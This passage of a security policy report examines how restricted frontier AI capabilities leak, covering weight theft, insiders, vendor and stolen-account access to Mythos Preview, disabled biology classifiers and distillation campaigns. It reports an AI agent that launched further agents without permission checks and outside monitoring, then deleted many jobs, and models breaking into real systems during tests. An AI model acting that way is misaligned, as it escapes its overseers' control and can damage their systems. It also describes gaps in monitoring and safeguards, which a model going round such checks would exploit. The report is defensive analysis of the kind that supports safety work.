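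Anthropic's protections are still substantial. A second employee has to approve requests for access to weights, and staff devices run only approved software. People with special cloud privileges must log in again every hour, and the systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even with a valid login. Limits on outgoing data make copying a file of several terabytes slower and easier to notice. Anthropic publicly describes ten controls, including these, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company blacked out caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't judge how complete the controls are.

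Few leading models are known to have been leaked or stolen. In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, citing news reports about LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. This is only mildly reassuring, because someone who steals weights to use them quietly has no reason to announce the theft. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

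### Sophisticated insiders

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated insider" as an insider who has standing access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. An unhappy engineer with no special skill in espionage would qualify. In another passage of the February report, Anthropic mentions only insiders with standing access. That could leave out a large group, since many more people may be able to request access than have it at any one time.

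There is also a dispute about whether staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose clouds run Anthropic's models, count as insiders. Anthropic has promised nothing about theft of the weights by sophisticated insiders. If a data-centre technician instead counts as an outsider who works for a supplier, Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage ought to apply. Anthropic's policy seems to support this reading, because it treats cloud companies as suppliers that need safeguards of their own. Critics doubt that Anthropic could keep the promise against companies that own the machines.

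RAND expects an SL3 developer to withstand disgruntled employees as well as criminals, and the experts it consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. A developer whose protections, by its own account, don't cover theft by any employee with access to the relevant systems therefore falls somewhat short of full SL3.

AI models can act as insiders too. Thiergart and colleagues count models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company as insiders, although their first draft contains no measures specific to that threat. In its August report, Anthropic described an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents without the usual permission checks and outside the company's monitoring. Staff found out only because one of those agents deleted a large number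 of jobs.

OpenAI's models reached stored company secrets in a July 2026 incident. The office of US Representative Casar has complained that Anthropic did not fully explain which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach.

### The footprint

A full model's footprint is the number of machines, sites, cloud partners and staff that handle its weights. Under arrangement A, where one full model serves everybody from behind safeguards, the footprint grows with the public service:

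1. Every public request runs on the full weights, even a request for a cake recipe.
2. More requests require more running copies. If one copy could serve 2,000 people a day, 100 million daily users would need 50,000 copies.
3. The developer spreads those copies over many data centres and rents space from several cloud companies. Anthropic, for instance, offered its Opus 4.6 model through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly.
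4. Each site has its own technicians, administrators and suppliers, and the developer has to deliver every new version of the weights to all of them.

Under arrangement B, the public's requests go to a redacted model. On the same assumptions, a privileged tier with 10,000 daily users would need five copies of the full model, plus a few spares. They would fit into one or two sites, with one cloud partner or none. The developer could also restrict access to the full weights to a few dozen people, close to the number some of RAND's experts wanted, without disrupting the public service.

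This small footprint is possible but not guaranteed, because developers also handle weights in settings other than serving customers. RAND distinguishes five settings in total, and arrangement B reduces exposure much more in some than in others.

| Setting | A: full model behind safeguards | B: redacted public model, separate full model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Full weights on a large cluster | Full weights on a large cluster, plus a training run for the redacted model |
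| Research and finetuning | Full weights | Redacted weights for most projects |
| The developer's own daily use | Full weights | Redacted weights, if staff accept them |
| Service to customers | Full weights at every site | Full weights only at the privileged tier's sites |
| Customers' own premises | Full weights, if the developer allows this | Redacted weights, unless a vetted customer gets the full model |

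Training is the hardest part to shrink. A developer might train the redacted model first and then add the withheld texts in a shorter run at a small secure site, but it would have to check that the resulting model was good enough. Limiting daily use of the full model takes discipline. If thousands of employees choose it for routine programming because it is slightly better, arrangement B loses much of its advantage.

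The benefit also depends on the attacker. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a type of attacker steals the weights through any one site. Let *s* be the chance that they do it through something all the sites share, such as the developer's login system or its senior engineers. If these chances are independent and there are *n* sites, the chance of at least one theft in a year is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

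Suppose that for criminals both *p* and *s* are 0.5%. Going from 40 sites to two reduces the yearly chance of a theft from 18.6% to 1.5%. For a state service, suppose that *p* is 2% and *s* is 40%. The same change then reduces the chance only from 73% to 42%. These figures are invented, but closing sites helps less whenever an attacker is good at exploiting what the sites have in common. It does nothing about a spy at headquarters or a compromised supplier whose software runs at every site.

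A small footprint also makes limits on outgoing data more useful. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, each user receives 20 answers a day and each answer is about five kilobytes. A public service with 100 million users sends out ten terabytes of answers a day, or 250 gigabytes from each of 40 sites. If the developer caps each site at ten times its normal traffic to allow for busy periods, a thief could copy all the weights out of one site in about 19 hours without exceeding the cap.

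The privileged tier's 10,000 users receive only one gigabyte a day, or half a gigabyte from each of two sites. With the same tenfold margin, the theft would take 400 days. A thief who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would still need 100 days, which would give the developer a chance to notice.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some found them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others found them ineffective and very disruptive. The calculation suggests that both groups could be right, but about different services. A limit that does almost nothing for a huge public service might be a serious obstacle to theft at a site that sends short text answers to a few thousand people, though it would not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

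A state service also has advantages that the arithmetic leaves out. It can wait 100 days, since the attacker in the SL5 draft is prepared to spend years. It can concentrate on the weaker of two sites. It may already have the necessary tools from earlier operations, so one more attack would require comparatively few new resources. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign service working in secret. A developer whose own government is willing to use force at home would find its weights much harder to protect.

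Against states, a small footprint helps mainly by making stronger protection affordable. A developer could not realistically put mantraps, escorts and specially built hardware around every server that answers the public, but it might do so for five copies of a full model in two buildings. Arrangement B therefore lets a developer approach SL4 for the restricted capability while the public service stays at a lower level. A developer that moves the full model to a smaller site without strengthening security gets only the modest reduction in the example.

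Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as developers close easier routes to a model's abilities with stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation. Redacting the public model would make theft more attractive still, because even a perfect jailbreak would no longer produce the restricted capability. A developer that chooses arrangement B should expect some of the attackers who previously tried to jailbreak the public model to target the full one instead. It should spend some of what it saves by guarding fewer machines on guarding those machines better.

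## Access through stolen accounts, contractors and vendors

To steal the model's weights, a thief has to get a very large file out of a guarded network. It is much easier to send the full model requests that the developer's servers accept as authorized.

The servers usually identify a customer by a login or an API key, which is a string of characters that the customer's software sends with each request. A vetted virologist may have shown a passport to get the key, but the server normally treats anyone who has it as the customer.

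People other than vetted users can also reach a full model. Developers pay outside firms, called vendors, to supply contractors who rate a model's answers or try to make it misbehave, and they let outside experts test models before release. Both groups often work on separate systems with fewer safeguards, which developers may not have considered part of the privileged tier.

| Way in | What the intruder needs | What the developer can do about it |
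|---|---|---|
| A vetted user's account | A stolen password, login token or API key | Notice odd behaviour, limit the number of requests, cancel the key |
| A contractor's account | A contractor who shares a login or looks after it badly | The same, if the developer logs what contractors do |
| A testing or labelling system | A job at a vendor, or a flaw in the vendor's software | The same, if somebody is watching that system |
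| Theft of the weights | Usually a skilled operation or a well-placed insider | Almost nothing once the copy has left |

The first three routes are therefore less harmful than theft for each day they stay open, but many more people are able to use them.

Criminals already collect logins and keys in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps, unpacked them and searched the code for keys that programmers had left inside. The criminal was one of a loose set of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. Affiliates also stole a victim's AI API keys from the victim's software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

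Another affiliate broke into a software company and took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Servers accept a login token as proof that the user has already logged in, so a thief can often skip the password and any further check. As far as Anthropic knows, none of these criminals used Mythos, but a security firm with access to a full model could easily be a customer of the next software company they break into.

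### Mythos Preview, April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said that only the 40 or so organisations in Project Glasswing would get it. A handful of hobbyists who sought information about unreleased AI models in a private Discord channel reportedly started using it the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public on April 21.

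A Discord-linked group gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model without advanced hacking. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used this person's login. They still had to find the model's web address. Hackers had earlier stolen data from Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI, and the leak included information about Anthropic's practices. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) adds that the group made an "educated guess" at the address based on how Anthropic had written the addresses of its other models.

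Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* reports that the group then built simple websites, and that a member claimed they could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Bloomberg's source said the group used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, wrote on April 23 that the group reportedly still had access.

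Almost all of this comes from one anonymous person, who backed up the story with screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. Anthropic did not deny it, but said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the unauthorised access was "bound to happen" and would become more likely with every organisation that Anthropic added. Glasswing had only about 40 members, but Lindner said thousands of people inside those companies probably had access. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model on launch* (2026) blamed the practice of restricting access through vendors' systems instead of technical controls. Meanwhile, Tech Brew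 noted that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no access to Mythos.

Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic's Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026) judged the leak most harshly. It called the leak a colossal failure if Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, and said Anthropic had exaggerated the danger if the leak was no big deal. But a model can be dangerous when used by a criminal and harmless when used by people who want to make websites, and Anthropic may have been lucky about who got in. The failure would still be serious, because the company had no control over which kind of user gained access.

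Both Lindner and the blogger also inferred that foreign intelligence services probably had access, since a few hobbyists did. A state could recruit a contractor at least as easily as the members of a Discord channel could find one among themselves, so the suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that any state did so.

In June, a person familiar with the matter told a reporter that the White House suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that this suspicion was part of the reason for the export controls the US government imposed on the model that month. But according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), nobody has explained the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had not brought up Chinese access to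 Mythos in their conversations. Fortune also describes a different route, in which the suspected group used a jailbreak that Amazon had discovered. If that is what happened, better account protection would not have prevented it.

### The stolen API key in Anthropic's risk report

In April, Anthropic followed up a tip from outside the company and found a leak at the vendors that label data for it. A few of the vendors' contractors had used a software flaw to obtain an API key, and with it they were running models they didn't need for their work. Anthropic described the incident in the risk report it published on August 14, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) has the fullest summary. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a security blogger's post, explains that the flaw was in a data collection platform and that the access ran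 through the vendors' environment instead of the service that ordinary customers use.

The route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and closed the route the same day. The company found that the contractors had not reached model weights, customer data or its core networks.

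This sounds very much like the Discord case. Both involved contractors, a vendor's system, Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models. Bloomberg's story on April 21 came exactly two weeks after the announcement on April 7. The different descriptions of the method are also fairly consistent, because someone calling an unreleased model over the internet would probably need both a working key and a correct guess about the model's name or address.

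The two accounts differ in several ways. The press described one contractor among a group of hobbyists, whereas Anthropic described several contractors at more than one vendor. The press reports mention a login, a leak and a guess, but no flaw in a data collection platform. If Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of a tip, the group can't have kept its access for long after Anthropic knew about it. But two days after Bloomberg's story, Quiroz-Gutierrez described the access as continuing, possibly repeating what Bloomberg's source had said earlier. Neither The Next Web's summary of the risk report nor the security blogger's mentions Discord. The two accounts probably describe the same event, so they shouldn't be counted as two break-ins, but this isn't settled.

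In either case, 90 minutes is a good result for the part of the response that Anthropic controlled. But that time is counted from when an outsider told the company, and by then the intruders had been able to use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. An intruder with a plan could have done a great deal in those two weeks and would have had no reason to tell a journalist.

Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the biological risk low. Thezvi agrees that the contractors probably weren't working on biological weapons and considers distillation a much more likely misuse.

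### Eleven months without biology classifiers

The same risk report describes a larger failure that involved no theft. In May 2025, Anthropic released its first models with classifiers meant to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. From then until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people used those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

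The contractors' traffic went unblocked because it carried a marker that Anthropic used to turn off blocking for internal traffic. The marker also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just grade a fixed list of answers.

Vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted these people. Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the less advanced of Anthropic's two levels of chemical and biological danger and covers weapons that already exist. Anthropic added in a footnote that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at a vendor as a red-teamer, someone who tests a model by trying to get harmful answers from it.

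To find out what had happened, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model check every message people sent during the period. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both good and bad uses, but nothing clearly concerning.

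The review is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors but less so about the people Anthropic was most worried about. A would-be attacker hired as a red-teamer could have asked dangerous questions as part of the job, and their transcripts would have been among the 378. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from that group, a single malicious transcript had only about an 8% chance of being read.

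Anthropic also argued that most of the conversations were too short to help someone much in developing a weapon, which it thinks would take repeated help over weeks. But the 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of 2,660 each, and a patient person could have spread a project over many short conversations. Anthropic is still probably right that nothing terrible happened, mainly because very few people want to make biological weapons.

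The company concluded that other gaps of this kind were now more likely to exist without its knowledge. It also revised its February risk report, which had rated the danger as "very low" without considering the contractors' platforms. It now says the rating should have been "low". Thezvi suggests that when somebody claims to have beaten the classifiers, there is a good chance that they found a way to avoid them rather than a jailbreak that works while they are running.

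An unprotected copy outside the official tier matters as much as the tier itself because an attacker can choose the easiest way in. Anthropic can demand a passport, a certificate and a description of the applicant's work before granting access to Mythos, but these checks don't stop an attacker who can get the same answers by taking a job rating chatbots. The potential harm has also grown since 2025. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it assessed that the model without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons, although it still placed the model below its higher danger level.

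If the public model were redacted, most contractors could rate it instead of the full model, and the same mistake with the classifiers would expose very little. Some contractors would still have to work on the full model to make it useful for virologists or security teams, but the developer could choose a much smaller group and vet them as carefully as it vets customers.

### What it means that Anthropic found no malicious use

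Anthropic nonetheless wrote in its September report on misuse, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, that it had found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos in its cyber cases. All of the malicious activity in those cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Across all seven types of harm in the report, the only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was illicit distillation.

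The statement carries some weight, because Anthropic does catch serious attackers. The report describes a spying operation with apparent links to the Russian state that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The spies used AI to rebuild their malware automatically whenever security software detected it. If dozens of groups like this had been using Mythos, Anthropic would probably have found at least one.

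The absence of detected misuse is much weaker evidence against a few careful intruders than against widespread misuse. Suppose there were *m* cases of malicious use and Anthropic had an independent chance *d* of detecting each one. The chance that it detected none of them is (1 − *d*)<sup>*m*</sup>. If *d* is 30%, 20 cases would almost certainly have produced at least one detection, but three cases would all have gone undetected about a third of the time. Nobody outside Anthropic knows *d*, and the company may have only a rough idea.

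For some routes, *d* was probably not very high. On the contractors' platforms, Anthropic had accidentally switched off the record of flagged exchanges. It learned of the stolen API key from a tip. Some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their requests and answers, so it can't search them later.

The count also depends on how long the models had been available. Mythos Preview had existed for less than five months by the end of August, and only a limited group could use it. Fable 5 had been public since June, with an interruption. Fable's design may also have affected the count, because anyone who tried to hack with it would often have been using the weaker Opus model instead. Anthropic credits Fable's and Mythos's safeguards with greatly reducing the models' ability to do harm.

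The statement could also be true even if people used Mythos without permission. If the press reports are accurate, the Discord group used it for two weeks to make websites, which isn't malicious activity in the report's sense. Harmful use is usually harder to discover than unauthorised access. Anthropic also presents the report as a selection of its most notable and novel cases, not a complete list. And the company's logs would not show someone running stolen weights on their own computers.

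### Vetting users and watching their accounts

The identity and competence checks in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program are a good way to keep out impostors, whether they apply under their own name or a false one. The checks do little to stop someone who later takes over an approved account, because its real owner has already passed them. Anthropic also depends on each organisation in the program to choose reliable users and remove their access when they leave.

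Monitoring is meant to deal with what vetting misses. Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days partly to catch attackers who split a project into harmless-looking requests. The security blogger notes a second reason in Anthropic's risk report. Attackers have taken over customers' accounts or keys and used them against those same customers, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests.

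Some customers, such as banks and hospitals, may not want an AI company to keep their data for even a day. In September, Anthropic introduced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as a combination of zero data retention and automated monitoring for misuse. The customer stores the requests and answers on its own systems, and Anthropic's software checks them there. Until this is available, eligible customers in the Cyber Verification Program who already have zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's product page. For now, then, some of the people with access to Anthropic's most dangerous capabilities are among those whose past activity the company is least able to examine. It would have the same difficulty examining the activity of an intruder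 who stole one of their keys.

Retaining data is also of little use if nobody reviews it. Outside the most common coding setups, Anthropic's main monitor of its own staff covered 0.2% of the traffic for most internal requests in which a model used tools. An intruder with an employee's login might have gone unnoticed for a long time. In August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had since extended monitoring to most other internal uses of its leading models as agents. It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to best practices, because models had broken into real systems during tests on outside partners' computers. These commitments should also help reduce the risk of access through testing partners, although they are less reliable than technical barriers.

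Suppliers remain a weak point even for companies that are careful with their own accounts. In October, AI agents reportedly got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Business systems don't run the models, but they may hold customer lists and correspondence that would help an attacker decide whose account to steal.

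Tech Brew reported that OpenAI released its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview. OpenAI has since produced a GPT-6 Cyber. Like Anthropic, it can check who an applicant is but not who is using the access key six months later. A developer can reduce this problem by tying the key to the customer's own network, making it expire after a few hours, and requiring a physical security key at each login. These measures make access less convenient, which is easier to justify for a small tier with dangerous capabilities than for the general public.

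Vetting can also go wrong when people disagree about who is trustworthy. In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier at the center of Anthropic's* (2026), one was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. The company's alleged ties to China alarmed US officials, and the White House told Anthropic to end its access. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials and triggered Anthropic* reports that Anthropic did so right away. SK Telecom denied any such ties, although its parent group does a lot of business in China and held a stake in a state-owned Chinese carrier until 2009.

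Anthropic could act on the suspicion at once, whether or not it was fair, because SK Telecom had hosted access to the model but not its weights.

Days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict both Mythos and Fable 5 to US citizens, which would have excluded some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut both models down. Fable, the public model, had the same weights as Mythos, and officials had heard that its safeguards could fail. They would have had less reason to include a redacted public model in the order. So a developer that separates the two models may also be able to withdraw the dangerous one in an emergency without cutting off users of the public model.

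### How exposure grows with the number of accounts

Lindner's remark that a leak becomes more likely with each new member can be put into numbers. Let *n* be the number of accounts that can use the full model, and let *p* be the chance that an intruder takes over any one of them during a year. If the accounts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one falls is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

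Suppose that *p* is 0.1%, an invented figure that would be a good record for ordinary office workers. *P* is then about 5% with 50 accounts, 63% with 1,000 and above 99.99% with 10,000. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users per organisation, so it would take only about 130 organisations at that limit to reach nearly 10,000 accounts.

Better protection for each account can't reduce *P* very much when the tier is this large. To reduce *P* to 10% with 10,000 accounts, the developer would have to reduce *p* to about one in 95,000. Halving *p* would reduce *P* only from 99.99% to 99.3%, so spending money on that looks wasteful.

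Halving *p*, the chance that a given account is stolen in a year, still helps. *P* measures only the chance that at least one account is stolen, whereas the expected number of stolen accounts is *n* × *p*, where *n* is the number of accounts. Halving *p* therefore reduces the expected number from ten a year to five. Detecting thefts sooner also reduces the harm. If a thief can use each of the ten accounts for three weeks, as the ShinyHunters affiliate did with the stolen API key, the total is 210 days of unauthorised use a year. If the developer notices each theft within a day, the total is at most ten days. A daily limit on requests would reduce the harm further. The developer of a large tier should therefore assume that some accounts will be stolen and put much of its effort into noticing quickly.

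Real accounts are not compromised independently of one another. The 2,100 sets of login tokens, for example, came from one break-in at one supplier. When many accounts depend on the same login system, the chance that at least one is compromised is lower than the formula gives, but a single break-in may expose hundreds at once. A developer might therefore have several small incidents in most years and occasionally a very large one.

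The most common mistake in estimating *n* would probably be to count only the people on the official list, rather than everyone who can reach the full model. Lindner guessed that thousands of people in the Glasswing companies had access to Mythos Preview. About 50,000 people passed through the contractors' platforms in the eleven months before Anthropic fixed the classifiers. Not all of them could have reached the newest model, but even a tenth would have been 5,000, roughly as many as in the whole official tier if Lindner was right. Employers had also vetted the people on the contractors' platforms less thoroughly than those in the official tier.

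The formula applies to dishonest users as well as stolen accounts. If one person in 100,000 would seriously try to misuse a full model, a group of 50 vetted specialists would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including at least one such person. A group of 50,000 contractors would have a 39% chance.

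## Copying the capability through the model's answers

Vetted users, and any intruder with one of their keys, can regularly get answers from the full model. Either can use those answers to train another model to imitate it, a process called distillation, which bypasses most of the developer's protections for the model's weights.

### How the copying works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. Copying a skill takes roughly five steps:

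1. The copier gathers thousands of questions that call for the skill.
2. They send the questions to the teacher and save its answers.
3. They discard wrong, repeated and badly written answers, or have the teacher do it.
4. They train the student on what remains until it gives similar answers to similar questions.
5. They set the student new problems, have a program or the teacher grade its attempts, and train it further on the attempts that worked.

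The first dataset can be small. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

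Copiers especially want reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Traces include abandoned attempts and corrections that the final answer leaves out. Developers usually hide them and show users a summary. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from the exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). For this reason, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) treats protecting exact traces as a matter of cyber safety.

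### What the student learns

Coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and the use of software tools seem to transfer well to a model trained on another model's answers. In its own experiments, Anthropic found large gains in these areas using fewer exchanges than Chinese companies have collected from its models.

The student doesn't become a full copy of the teacher. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, told the US Senate in April that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, but lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). A White House memorandum from the same week also said that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*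 (2026). How good the student gets depends partly on the number of answers and the computing power available, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

There is no good overall measurement of how much a model gains from distillation, which means training it on another model's answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that to measure it, researchers would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied answers. For a leading model, that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research group, has found that distillation improved some publicly available models on specific tests. Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain that pattern, but so could Chinese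 developers focusing on skills that sell.

None of these measurements concerns virology. Written knowledge, such as a laboratory protocol, should be easy to copy because the answers contain it. Practical judgement about failing experiments is probably harder to copy unless many of the questions deal with such experiments.

None of the teacher model's safeguards carry over to the copy, so a successful copy of a restricted capability would be a new full model without the original developer's classifiers or monitoring. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has such a model, others can distil freely from it. If that developer publishes the model's weights, everyone else can use them too.

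### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of example solutions to finetune its R1 model.

Anthropic's September report describes later campaigns by seven companies and gives totals for five of them.

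| Company | Exchanges observed | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The exchanges total about 190 million, and Alibaba accounts for four fifths of them. Some had purposes other than collecting new answers. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already extracted.

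In a joint advisory on September 8, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling U.S. AI models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the extraction, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the advisory gave no direct evidence of state direction.

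China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless the next day. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese regulators had also defended distillation as standard practice in talks with US officials in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing specific. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment on its use of American models' answers.

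The ministry is right about the technique. Toner says that the leading AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and the US agencies accept that distillation is legitimate in itself. The agencies object to the scale and the deception. According to Anthropic, the Chinese companies used false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen API keys. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees the copying as the main reason the Chinese have narrowed the gap, but Toner doubts that it is.

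These campaigns targeted general ability and used ordinary access to public models. Anthropic has seen no attempt to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. CyberScoop's and SecureWorld's accounts of the advisory mention no Claude model more advanced than Fable 5, which anyone could buy. Someone with a privileged account might have carefully collected a small number of answers without being noticed, but there is no public evidence of this.

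Zhipu came closest to targeting a restricted capability. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, it built hacking puzzles from public lists of software flaws and tried to collect Fable's solutions. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu's staff eventually gave up and switched to another American developer's top model and Anthropic's older Opus 4.6, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. If a developer redacts only its newest public model, copiers may therefore move to an older one.

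### What a copier could get from each tier

Someone who sent 151 million questions to a well-redacted public model would get many good programming answers but very little virology. In arrangement A, they would only have to get past the safeguards to get the virology too.

Redaction doesn't prevent all dangerous copying. Anthropic found that distilling a leading model can help the student model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even if the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. This is probably because better general reasoning helps the student use what it learned elsewhere. General ability also has military uses. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), another Reuters investigation, reports that Chinese researchers trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models. A redacted teacher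 might help a student less with biology than an ordinary teacher would, but it would still help. This risk is the same in arrangement D, so it doesn't count against keeping a full model.

To copy the restricted capability directly, someone would have to collect answers from the privileged tier, where a large campaign would be hard to hide. Suppose again that the tier has 10,000 users who each receive 20 answers a day, for a daily total of 200,000. At its peak, Alibaba made nearly 3 million requests a day, 15 times the tier's traffic. Its accounts averaged more than 800 requests a day each. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts, Alibaba switched to another. Switching would be much harder if every account holder had to pass a background check.

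A copier could take over ten accounts and ask 20 questions a day from each. At that rate, collecting the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would take 219 years, but collecting 5,000, as the Shanghai researchers did, would take only 25 days. Limits on volume therefore work well against copying a model's broad abilities but poorly against copying a single narrow skill, which a restricted capability may be. They also work less well for cybersecurity than for biology, because a security team's AI agents may send thousands of requests a day in their normal work, and a copier's questions could easily go unnoticed among them.

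### A laboratory loses its saved conversations

Someone copying a model can also get its answers without querying it. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The apps and routing services those people used to reach Claude had logged the conversations and sold them. Data held by suppliers can also be stolen. Hackers who broke into Mercor in the spring took four terabytes of data, much of it probably usable for training AI, according to Toner.

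A virology laboratory might have 30 vetted researchers who each receive 20 answers from the model per working day. If the laboratory saves every answer, as laboratories tend to, it will have 300,000 after two years of 250 working days each. At five kilobytes per answer, they take up 1.5 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. Someone who breaks into the file server could copy them all.

The developer's defences don't help here. Classifiers and volume limits had nothing to detect, because vetted people asked every question, for good reasons and at a normal pace. The developer may never learn of the theft unless the laboratory notices and reports it.

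The thief can read and use the answers without training a model, and detailed advice on the laboratory's own experiments may be the most dangerous part of the archive. The thief can also train a student model on the answers. If 5% of them contain restricted material, the thief would have 15,000 restricted answers, three times as many as the Shanghai researchers selected. However, they would cover only that one laboratory's subjects, with many near-repeats and probably no full reasoning traces. The student model might become quite good at those subjects but remain weak at the rest of virology.

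As with stolen weights, nobody can take back the stolen archive. But the thief gets only a small part of the capability and, unlike someone with a stolen account, can't ask the full model a follow-up question. The loss could be much larger if laboratories shared a supplier. A single break-in at an electronic notebook company that kept the conversations of a hundred laboratories this size could expose 30 million answers.

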